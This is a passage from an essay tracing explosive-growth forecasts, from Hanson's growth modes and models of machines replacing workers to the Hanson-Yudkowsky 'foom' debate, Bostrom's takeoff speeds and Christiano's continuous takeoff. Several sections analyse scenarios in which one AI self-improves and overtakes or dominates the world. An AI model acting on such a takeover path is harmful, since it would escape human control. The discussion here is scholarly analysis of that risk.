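| Three modes | Growth of world product | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Three modes | Growth of the dominant term itself | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published them. The forecast of a change "within the next century" is based on the other seven, two of which fall after 2100.

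Hanson also illustrated such a transition, using a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same parameter for gradualness as the change to industry. He supposed that the new mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raised that year's growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value. The year before, the effect would have been under 0.4 per cent. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. In this model, even a gradual transition would transform the world within a few years of first appearing in the statistics.

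Hanson gave one practical reason to think such growth was possible. Computer hardware had doubled in power every one to two years for decades. If computers replaced most human labour, as in a separate model of his, the economy might double in about a year, or much less.

### The test on data up to 1900

To test the method, Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and projected them to 2000. World product rose 37-fold over the century. The four-exponential model predicted a 35-fold rise, which is impressively close given two world wars and a depression. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold rise. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but its date for industry overtaking farming moved from 2020 to 2060. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

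This test is easier than forecasting the next mode. By 1900 the industrial transition was well under way, so the models only had to extrapolate it, whereas the forecast concerns a mode that does not yet appear in the data. A fairer test would be a forecast made in 1700, based only on animal brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years for the next mode. That forecast would have correctly predicted growth enormously faster than farming's, when hardly anyone expected it, but the predicted growth would have been two and a half to four times as fast as the 15-year doubling that Hanson took as current in 2000.

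### From months to days

Hanson's forecast doubling time got shorter with each version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a transition within the next 50 years or so to a doubling time of between one month and four years. The four-year figure follows from the four exponentials if the next jump is as small as the last. When he announced a revision in March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) spoke of a doubling time of weeks and said he was "basically" predicting a singularity in the next century. In the May version, he put the doubling time at one to two weeks.

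In the December 2000 abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years". This claim was more tentative than the 1998 one, even though the predicted growth was much faster. Little new had happened in the economy between 1998 and 2000. Much of the difference between a doubling time of four years and one of two weeks comes from treating the rise of industry as one slow transition instead of two quick ones, so anyone who quotes the shorter figure is relying on that choice.

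### How much three jumps can support

Even if Hanson's main assumption is correct, and each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, three past draws are weak evidence about a fourth. The chance that the fourth falls between the smallest and largest of the first three is one half, whatever the distribution. Excluding animal brains, which were never an economy, leaves two draws and lowers the chance to one in three. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore has at best an even chance of containing the next mode's doubling time.

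The draws are estimates that depend on definitions. If industry's doubling time is taken as the 15 years observed around 2000, industry grows only about 60 times faster than farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of three months. The number of doublings in the hunting mode depends partly on where the series begins. De Long's series starts at one million BC, and on Deevey's figures population doubled only five times between then and 10,000 BC, compared with the 8.9 doublings of world product that Hanson counted from two million BC.

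There is also no strong argument that the pattern will continue. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, conceded in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that he saw no very strong reason for modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but he still found Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. That seems fair if the guess is only that growth could jump again by a lot, but a doubling time in weeks is much harder to defend.

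In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that his model predicted a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had described a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would be an extra jump that his model does not include. Hanson pointed to new finds that supported his prediction. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages.

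Those finds count against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but they are weaker evidence for the modes, because Kremer's continuous feedback would also predict early and gradual beginnings. Hanson's fitted model from 2000 also lacks such a long acceleration. With a power of 2.4, farming would first have doubled the old hunting growth rate around 7900 BC, some 90,000 years after the acceleration in the blog post begins.

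The model in Roodman's Open Philanthropy essay provides better evidence for a real break. It assumes smooth growth with random shocks and no breaks. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, the world product of 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to the data before each of those dates. One high figure could be chance, but three in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Roodman was more doubtful about the earliest part of Hanson's series. He started his own in 10,000 BC because earlier figures are especially conjectural, and because before language, which he dated to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, an invention may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. If so, Hanson's hunting mode combines two quite different processes.

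### Growth that depends on the date

A deeper difficulty is that the model has no causal theory. In the equation used by von Foerster and Kremer, growth depends on the current population, so a plague that killed half of it would leave fewer inventors and slow growth. Each term in Hanson's equation rises with the date on its own schedule, so nothing that happens to the economy in 1500 can hasten or delay the arrival of industry.

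One can get around this mathematically. Roodman notes that a sum of exponentials solves a simple system of linear differential equations, in which each part of the economy grows at its own fixed rate. The state of the world is then the size of each part. But Hanson did not make that argument, and it has the odd implication that every mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, with the later ones too small to notice. The industrial term in the four-exponential model doubles every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Going back to 4700 BC means halving it about 440 times, which leaves less than 10^−132 of its 1903 size, too little to represent any real activity.

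Hanson sketched two mechanisms that are more believable. A new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or the number of chances to discover one might be proportional to the economy's size. Either would make the timing of a new mode depend on the state of the economy. The equation he fitted includes neither mechanism, so its good fit is not evidence for them.

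If the size of the economy does trigger the jumps between modes, the modes begin to resemble the hyperbola they were meant to replace, except that the growth rate rises in steps. World product doubled 8.9 times under hunting, after which the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. World product doubled 7.6 times under farming, after which the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. Dividing the doublings of the growth rate by the doublings of world product gives growth exponents of about 0.89 and 0.95, a little below the value of 1 in Kremer's simple model.

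Roodman observes that Hanson's model also ends in a singularity if the revolutions keep coming, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. If the economy doubled every two weeks in the next mode, and each mode lasted eight doublings before giving way to one 150 times faster, the first would take 16 weeks, the second about 18 hours, and all the rest together only a few minutes. Hanson did not follow the sequence that far. He expected physical limits to stop it within a few decades at most, since even a mode that doubled every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than in any earlier mode, would be over in forty years.

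## Growth models in which machines replace workers, 1998 to 2017

The curves of von Foerster, Kremer and Hanson suggest that growth could jump again, but they do not model machines. To find a mechanism for such a jump, a few economists used the production function to work out what would happen if machines did the work of people. Hanson did this early, in the same year he was fitting his growth modes, and was somewhat sceptical at first.

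### Patience and wealth as limits on investment

In his June 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson treats growth as the outcome of a market in which savers provide capital and technology provides projects to invest it in. Savers want a return of about 3 per cent to compensate for their impatience, plus the rate at which they expect to get richer, because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. Investors keep only part of what their projects yield, because other firms copy their ideas.

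Let x be the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, divided by the share of the gains that investors keep. With impatience at p and population growth at n, Hanson's equations imply

growth of total consumption = x × (p − n) / (1 − x)

Hanson put x at 68 per cent for 1995, when population was growing by 1.4 per cent a year, and the formula then gives growth of 3.4 per cent. If x rises to 90 per cent, growth is 14 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 30 per cent. In Hanson's slow mode, x is low, better technology mainly leads people to invest more, and growth changes little. The fast mode begins as x approaches 100 per cent.

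Hanson estimated that x rose from 13 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1825 and 50 per cent in 1905. If that trend continued, x would reach nearly 100 per cent around 2150. Nobody had measured x, and Hanson calculated these values from past growth rates using the same equations. The 2150 date is therefore an extrapolation of growth in another form, and the 1750 figure comes from only two countries.

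He doubted that any single invention could bring the date forward. Firms race to be first with a promising project, so they start it as soon as it looks barely profitable and lose the extra return they could have earned by waiting. Growth therefore depends on the worst project that still attracts money. To raise the return on that project, a technology has to improve almost every kind of capital, because an input that lags behind the rest becomes a bottleneck. For example, even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for its transport, which made up most of the price. A machine that could do any job might meet this condition, since almost every project needs labour, but the computers of 1998 did not.

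### What changes when machines supply the labour

The effect of such a machine follows from the standard production function,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

If people reinvest a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

s × A × (L/K)^(1−α) − δ

When only humans supply labor (L) and the population is steady, each round of investment lowers the ratio of labor to capital (L/K), and growth slows until new machines only replace worn-out ones.

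Now suppose that owners can turn a unit of capital into either an ordinary machine or a machine worker, and that machine workers greatly outnumber people. Owners get the most output by putting a share α of their capital into ordinary machines and the rest into workers. Both inputs then grow in step, and the production function becomes

Y = c × A × K

where K is now all capital, including the machine workers, and c is a constant (about 0.53 when α is one third). Capital grows at the rate s × c × A − δ, which no longer depends on how much capital there already is. Diminishing returns have gone. If technology stands still, reinvestment alone produces exponential growth for ever, and if technology improves, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

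Suppose reinvestment adds 8 per cent to the capital stock each year while 5 per cent wears out, and technology improves by a steady 1 per cent a year. Output at first grows by about 4 per cent a year. Seventy years later technology has doubled, reinvestment adds 16 per cent, and output grows by 12 per cent. After another 70 years it grows by 28 per cent. Growth is superexponential even though invention does not speed up, but output stays finite at every date. Davidson later built his case for explosive growth on models of this kind.

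### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson had a first model of this sort ready by September 1998, which he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In his 2001 revision, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he tried to reconcile two views of automation. Machines had so far mostly made workers more valuable, but many computer scientists expected machines to replace them. Both had happened to horses. Carriages made them more useful, and then cars replaced them.

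In Hanson's model, machines replace workers in the jobs that machines take over and complement workers in other jobs. When a computer does one job well, all the other jobs become more valuable, including those that people do. At first computers are expensive and do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage. As they get cheaper they take over more, and once they do most jobs, the number of people hardly affects growth. Human wages rise at first and may later fall as fast as computer prices.

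The simplest version has three inputs, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for all other capital. These add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose this deliberately, to rule out superexponential growth and keep his estimates conservative. He assumed that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, that population grows by 1.5 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. Steady growth, in per cent a year, is then

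before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

after: (1 + 0.27 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. In the formula for the growth rate, the numerator becomes five times as large because labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator halves because labour can be accumulated.

Most of this jump depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If prices stopped falling once machines had replaced people, the second formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3 per cent, which is no faster than before. If prices halved every four years, it would give about 25 per cent. Hanson's headline figure therefore assumes that a complete machine worker keeps getting cheaper as fast as computer hardware did. In a fuller model, he treated software as a separate input whose price does not fall as hardware prices do. The general pattern held,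 but he gave no new growth rate.

The doubling time also depends on other assumptions. Raising all the exponents by a fifth brings it below six months. If people keep a fifth of labour's role for themselves, perhaps because customers value being served by a human, it lengthens from 18 months to 27.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. Reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without end. That version is hard to take seriously as a forecast, because growth explodes once machines take over 4% of labour's role.

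The takeover could be quick. In a version with a continuous range of jobs, ranked by people's advantage over computers, Hanson assumed that this advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way along the range as it is one quarter of the way along. Machines then go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years. He also assumed that output per person was already growing by 22 per cent a year, which partly presupposes the result. But with the 2.8 per cent growth of his "before" case, the same equations still give only about six years.

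To show that such growth was not absurd, he cited his growth-mode fit. Its median forecast at the time was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nearly two decades later, William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his work on climate change, observed in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that mainstream macroeconomics still had very little on the subject. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year and looked for early signs of one in American data. He revised the paper in 2017, and the journal version appeared in 2021.

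His model combines labour with "information capital" (computers, software and the like), which improves by 10 per cent a year. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below 1, information capital receives a shrinking share of income, and its progress eventually stops mattering. If it is above 1, that share approaches 100 per cent, and the economy comes to resemble the one in which output is proportional to capital. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth went off the chart after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, pointed out the odd feature that growth in the model accelerates while the rate of innovation never changes.

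Nordhaus also considered whether consumers might shift their spending towards the fastest-improving goods. At most this would raise overall growth to the rate of the fastest sector. He examined American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 and found a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is a mild case of Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who argued that industries with slow productivity growth tend to absorb a rising share of spending.

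For production, Nordhaus's 2017 revision has six tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
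| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden productivity growth in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint, common in Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If better computers were making airlines or shops much more efficient, the gain should appear in the productivity of those industries. For free services that go directly to consumers, Nordhaus estimated in the 2015 version that the unmeasured value of personal internet use was roughly 0.7 per cent of American output, too little to hide an acceleration.

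Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a comparable share of all capital. The 2100 date depends heavily on the starting year chosen for the trend. Capital's share had risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and at that pace the wait would more than double. Nordhaus also warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

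Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the American economy was not on the path of his own model in 2015, but much weaker evidence about the kind of change Hanson described. In Hanson's simplest model, growth is steady, capital's share is constant, and computers make up a constant share of the value of capital until a machine worker becomes cheaper than a person. An economist applying Nordhaus's tests a year before that point would find no sign of the coming change.

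### Singularities and essential tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of "singularity". In the milder kind, growth is superexponential but output stays finite, while in the more extreme kind output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. The milder kind follows if technology keeps improving and machines do every task in the production of goods. The more extreme kind becomes possible if machines also take over research, because a larger economy can then build more researchers.

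Full automation may not even be necessary. Suppose that machines do a share α of the tasks in making goods and a share β of the tasks in research, that the tasks in each combine in Cobb-Douglas form, and that population is constant. As in Kremer's model, φ says how much existing knowledge helps in making more. If output rises in proportion to technology, it reaches infinity in finite time when

β > (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

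If φ is one half, automating half the tasks in both sectors is more than enough. If φ is 0 and machines do a third of the work of making goods, they must do over two thirds of the research. If φ is −1, the same research effort adds half as much once knowledge has doubled, and even fully automated research is not enough unless machines also do more than half the work of making goods. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as on how much work machines can do.

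Partial automation is enough for explosive growth only because the Cobb-Douglas form gives tasks an elasticity of substitution of 1. This also explains why jobs reserved for humans only slowed growth in Hanson's model. The main model of Aghion and colleagues assumes an elasticity below 1, in line with Baumol's argument. As machines improve, the tasks they do become cheap, and most of the value of output comes from the tasks they cannot do. Output then cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what people can accomplish in those remaining tasks, even with unlimited capital. Explosive growth therefore requires machines to do all the essential tasks, which is a stricter version of Hanson's 1998 point about bottlenecks.

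In the same model, automation can continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do each year, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income need not approach 100 per cent. With an elasticity of one half and no other technical progress, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year makes output per person grow by 2 per cent, about the rate in the richest countries.

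On this account, growth would have been just as steady in the past whether or not machines eventually do everything, so its steadiness is no evidence that they never will. It does count against the idea that each further step of automation must speed up growth. The forecast then depends on whether there will still be essential tasks that machines can't do, and for how long.

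## How growth modes entered the AI takeoff debate, 2008 to 2014

Hanson had already cited his growth modes in his work on machine workers, but only to show that very fast growth was not absurd. In 2008 he used them to argue about how AI would arrive. He thought the modes suggested that another jump in growth was coming, and that machine intelligence was its most likely cause. Farming and industry had spread widely without making any small group dominant, so he expected that AI probably would spread the same way. Yudkowsky rejected this last inference and the method behind it.

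### From a jump in growth to machine labour

Hanson began the argument in June 2008 with *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. For industry's doubling time, he now used the observed 15 years instead of the older fitted figure of 6.3 years. He still wrote that after another jump like the last two, the world economy would double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range of three weeks to three months. The faster range roughly fits the 6.3-year figure.

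Hanson begins the printed article by expecting a break "more dramatic" than the farming and industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that a break "just as dramatic" may come.

Hanson looked for the cause by elimination, much as he had in his 1998 argument about bottlenecks. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of the economy, and radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was under 10 per cent of American output. He concluded that only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up the whole economy a hundredfold. This conclusion comes from growth theory, and the statistics of past growth modes are not evidence for or against it.

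Machines had been replacing workers for two centuries without any such jump, so Hanson had to explain why the next machines would be different. As in his earlier model, machines would take over more tasks as computing got cheaper. But he expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are computer models of individual scanned brains. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, so a small fall in the cost of computing would let machines take over many tasks at once. Growth would then jump even if no machine were smarter than a human.

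### Who captures a transition

Also in June 2008, Hanson described his method on his blog as an outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of past cases rather than the details of the present one. Psychologists had found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips. Hanson thought writers on AI were making the same mistake when they built detailed stories of how a superintelligence might emerge and forgot how quickly errors pile up in such stories.

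In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky thought that one AI might go through this process quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, an event that people in the debate called "foom". He and Hanson argued about it in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

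Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

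Hanson saw the same pattern in the great transitions. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but the winners in the transitions to farming and industry gained much smaller leads over everyone else. He attributed these smaller leads mainly to leaks of information, which let others copy the leader. Trade has a similar effect, because a firm that buys from its rivals makes them richer as it grows. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 10 per cent.

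Growth rates alone cannot support this conclusion, because they measure how fast the total rises and not who gets it. Hanson relied on a second pattern, in which later transitions were more equal than earlier ones, and that pattern depends mostly on two cases. Yudkowsky asked him what made Engelbart different from the "two previous occasions" when a takeover of the world succeeded, and added that he did not mean farming or industry.

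### Whether the past transitions are the right comparison

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for problems that closely resemble earlier ones, such as most building or software projects. He also agreed that engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one, because they know the physics precisely. He thought advanced AI fit neither case. He argued that when the underlying causes change, a forecaster can only reason loosely about the new ones and draw conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He called this the "weak inside view".

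His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at a constant speed. If minds a million times faster took over the research, Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the old doubling time to hold. He would predict faster progress, but not how much faster. He thought Hanson was likewise extending a series of growth rates produced by human thought into a period when that thought would no longer be the same.

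Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series didn't continue. Hanson replied that he wouldn't be very surprised, since he gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. He also put the probability of a sudden takeover at under 1 per cent. If the series has at least a one in four chance of failing, a takeover must have a probability of less than 4 per cent even in the cases where it fails. The growth modes can't support that figure, so it has to rest on his arguments about leaks and small insights.

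The two also disagreed about which events belonged on the list. Yudkowsky thought farming set "too low a standard" and began his own history with the first molecule that could copy itself. He cared about the search for better designs and regarded the amount of living material as only a measure of its progress. If someone had replaced several tons of the first replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the mass of life would have fallen, but evolution would have advanced by billions of years. World product could be misleading in the same way if the important change were in the quality of thinking.

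Hanson answered that new concepts are "way too easy" to invent. He wanted people to show that a concept could explain familiar things before they applied it to the distant future. He thought growth economics had passed this test and Yudkowsky's notion of optimisation had not.

Later Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called the difficulty "reference class tennis". A commenter had put the singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had supposedly come true. Hanson put it in the class of economic transitions and got almost the opposite forecast. Each could claim to be taking the outside view. This is a strong objection to treating any single class as decisive, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's causal story is right, and people can disagree just as freely about causes.

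### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

After the debate, Yudkowsky tried to put his side into economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). He asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its thinking in better thinking, whether through more hardware, faster hardware or improved algorithms. He drew the basic idea from the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

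For AI, a k below 1 means that each improvement makes the next one so much smaller that progress soon stops. A k slightly above 1 gives steady growth spread across an economy of people and machines, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view. Yudkowsky himself thought k could be far above 1 for a single AI.

The delay before reinvestment matters as much as the return. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour, with every gain reinvested, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that pays out a hundredfold at the year's end. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Doubling took that long because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new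 chip factories would improve slowly, while one that could rewrite its own code or rent more computers might not have to wait.

Yudkowsky also worked through a deliberately naive version of Moore's law. Suppose that researchers of constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In continuous form this is the hyperbolic equation with a growth exponent of 1, the same as in Kremer's simple model, but with faster researchers in place of a larger population. Yudkowsky thought only that research would go substantially faster, and did not believe the date or even the shape of the curve. He argued that anyone who denied the speedup had to explain why chips should suddenly become harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

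Yudkowsky defended this sort of reasoning with an argument from macroeconomics. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held only while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank tried to exploit the trade-off, people changed their expectations and the relation shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the behaviour that produces such a pattern instead of relying on the pattern. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson likewise needed to model what produced his growth curves.

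He therefore treated the growth modes as one of many facts that a good theory of returns would have to explain. Others were that chess programs had improved steadily with ever larger amounts of computing power, and that the number of scientific papers had grown heavily without an obvious speed-up in discovery. These trends follow different curves, and he saw no reason to choose one of them as the model for AI. He also thought Hanson's forecast was too precise, because nobody knew enough to put the next doubling time between a month and a year.

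Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to produce. But natural selection and software engineering are very different processes, and he said that as progress gets harder for one, it need not get harder for the other. His evidence therefore shares some of the weakness he found in Hanson's, because it takes a pattern from one kind of cause and applies it to another.

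Yudkowsky's criticism of Hanson's emulation economy, where growth came from adding more minds of human quality, was stronger. No number of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's work, so Yudkowsky expected faster, larger and above all better-designed minds to add more than extra copies would. Responding to a draft, Hanson said that leaving these effects out of a formal model did not mean he thought them negligible.

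Yudkowsky did not expect the world economy to accelerate much without such minds. If human brains stayed the same and nothing else improved thinking itself, he found it plausible that technology would bring about as much change between 2000 and 2100 as it had in the previous century. His intelligence explosion does not require a growing economy beforehand, whereas Hanson's transition happens within the economy.

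### Local and global explosions

High returns still leave open whether one AI project would pull away from the others. Yudkowsky noted that if knowledge breeds knowledge, the most advanced country should be moving ever further ahead, yet China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by 3. China could import what others had already learned. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because the genes behind their better brains never passed to the chimpanzees. He described two extreme cases for AI:

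| | Local explosion | Global explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing between AIs | Designs differ too much to exchange improvements | AIs trade improvements freely |
| Projects | Few, and mostly secret | Many, which sell or publish their work |
| Main source of progress | One AI's changes to itself | The whole economy of AIs and researchers |
| A lead of a few days | Becomes decisive | Stays small, because others catch up |

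Much of this list overlaps with Hanson's list of factors that make competitors more or less equal, and he and Yudkowsky agreed on most of those factors. They disagreed about how large the returns to self-improvement would be. Yudkowsky argued that large enough returns would produce a single winner regardless of the other factors. In his most extreme example, which he did not find plausible, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, and no rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds.

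### Bostrom's clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought both lines of thought to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its first chapter begins with growth modes. Bostrom repeats the doubling times from Hanson's three-mode model and points out that another jump of similar size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. He finds it hard to imagine such growth without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. But his argument does not depend on the extrapolation, and he says there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously.

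When he comes to takeoff, Bostrom leaves world product behind. He measures the time between the first machine with roughly human-level general intelligence and the first that is radically superintelligent. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed depends on a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

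Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does its own design work and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would probably leave one project far ahead, because a second project was unlikely to be taking off at the same time. With a slow takeoff, several projects could develop side by side.

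The length of a takeoff does not distinguish Hanson's picture from Yudkowsky's, however. An economy of emulations might double every month while every machine in it was still no more intelligent than a person, so Bostrom's takeoff period would not have ended even though the economy had changed beyond recognition. A two-year takeoff would also be "moderate" whether it involved thousands of firms or one laboratory.

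A fast growth mode makes leads more dangerous. Suppose two projects both grow at the speed of the world economy, and one is six months ahead. If the economy doubles every 15 years, the leader is about 2 per cent larger. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 8,000 times larger, provided that the follower cannot catch up by copying or buying what the leader has learned. Hanson forecast extremely fast growth, so his other forecast, that no small group will take over, depends even more on how quickly knowledge leaks. Christiano later tested for a slow takeoff by the growth of world output instead of by elapsed time, as Bostrom had. In doing so he took up a question that Hanson and Yudkowsky had left unsettled, which was whether a fast new growth mode implies a sudden local breakthrough or whether the whole world could speed up together.

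## Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

Christiano argued that the whole world would probably speed up together, over several years. He made the historical case in *Hyperbolic growth*, a short 2017 blog post, and the case about AI in *Takeoff speeds*, a longer essay from February 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as the heir to Hanson's side of the debate, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

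### Counting time in doublings

The 2017 post starts by listing how long world output took to double each time, beginning in the year 1. The last column below shows each doubling time divided by the next one.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Speed-up over the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | – |
| 1570 | 600 | 1.7 times |
| 1765 | 200 | 3 times |
| 1860 | 100 | 2 times |
| 1900 | 40 | 2.5 times |
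| 1940 | 40 | none |
| 1960 | 20 | 2 times |
| 1975 | 15 | 1.3 times |
| 1995 | 20 | slower |

By Christiano's count the next doubling had already taken more than 20 years and was still unfinished in 2017.

Like Hanson, Christiano used De Long's estimates, but he left out the fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. Without it, the estimates are closer to a measure of how much food an economy could produce, and he trusted them more for comparisons with the distant past. He said he had not checked how De Long derived them.

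Christiano mainly argued from the list that growth had accelerated enormously but gradually, with no doubling more than about three times as fast as the one before. If time is measured in doublings instead of years, he wrote, about half of history belongs to the rapid accelerations around the farming and industrial revolutions. By that measure, fast acceleration is fairly common rather than a rare break between long steady periods. Hanson had also counted doublings, but he used them to measure how long each growth mode lasted, while Christiano did not divide history into modes.

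The list supports him only in part. It begins thousands of years after the start of farming and includes just two doublings before 1600, so it mostly covers the transition to industry, which is also slow in Hanson's three-mode model. The list is therefore good evidence that industry arrived gradually, but not that growth follows a single smooth curve, a claim that *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* later questioned.

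Christiano also used doublings to forecast technology. He argued that someone in 10,000 BC could have predicted when people would fly into space or automate fishing to within a few per cent by estimating the date of the industrial revolution. They could have estimated that date by noticing that the economy doubled about every 4,000 years and guessing "a few doublings from now". Three doublings of that length do end around AD 2000. But this works partly by luck, because population alone doubled more than six times between 10,000 BC and 1500, and the extra doublings fit only because they got shorter.

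Christiano expected the economy to start doubling every few years after a few more doublings, in something like 20 to 80 years. In his example, a 20-year doubling ended in 2025 and was followed by doublings that took 10, 5, 2 and 1 years. The last of these ended in 2043, and the economy doubled again half a year later. He had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He knew that growth had been slowing for forty years, but thought extending that trend indefinitely was at least as speculative as extending the longer record.

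### Weaker AI comes first

The post contains almost nothing about how AI would produce such a sequence. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano gave an argument that does not depend on figures for ancient output.

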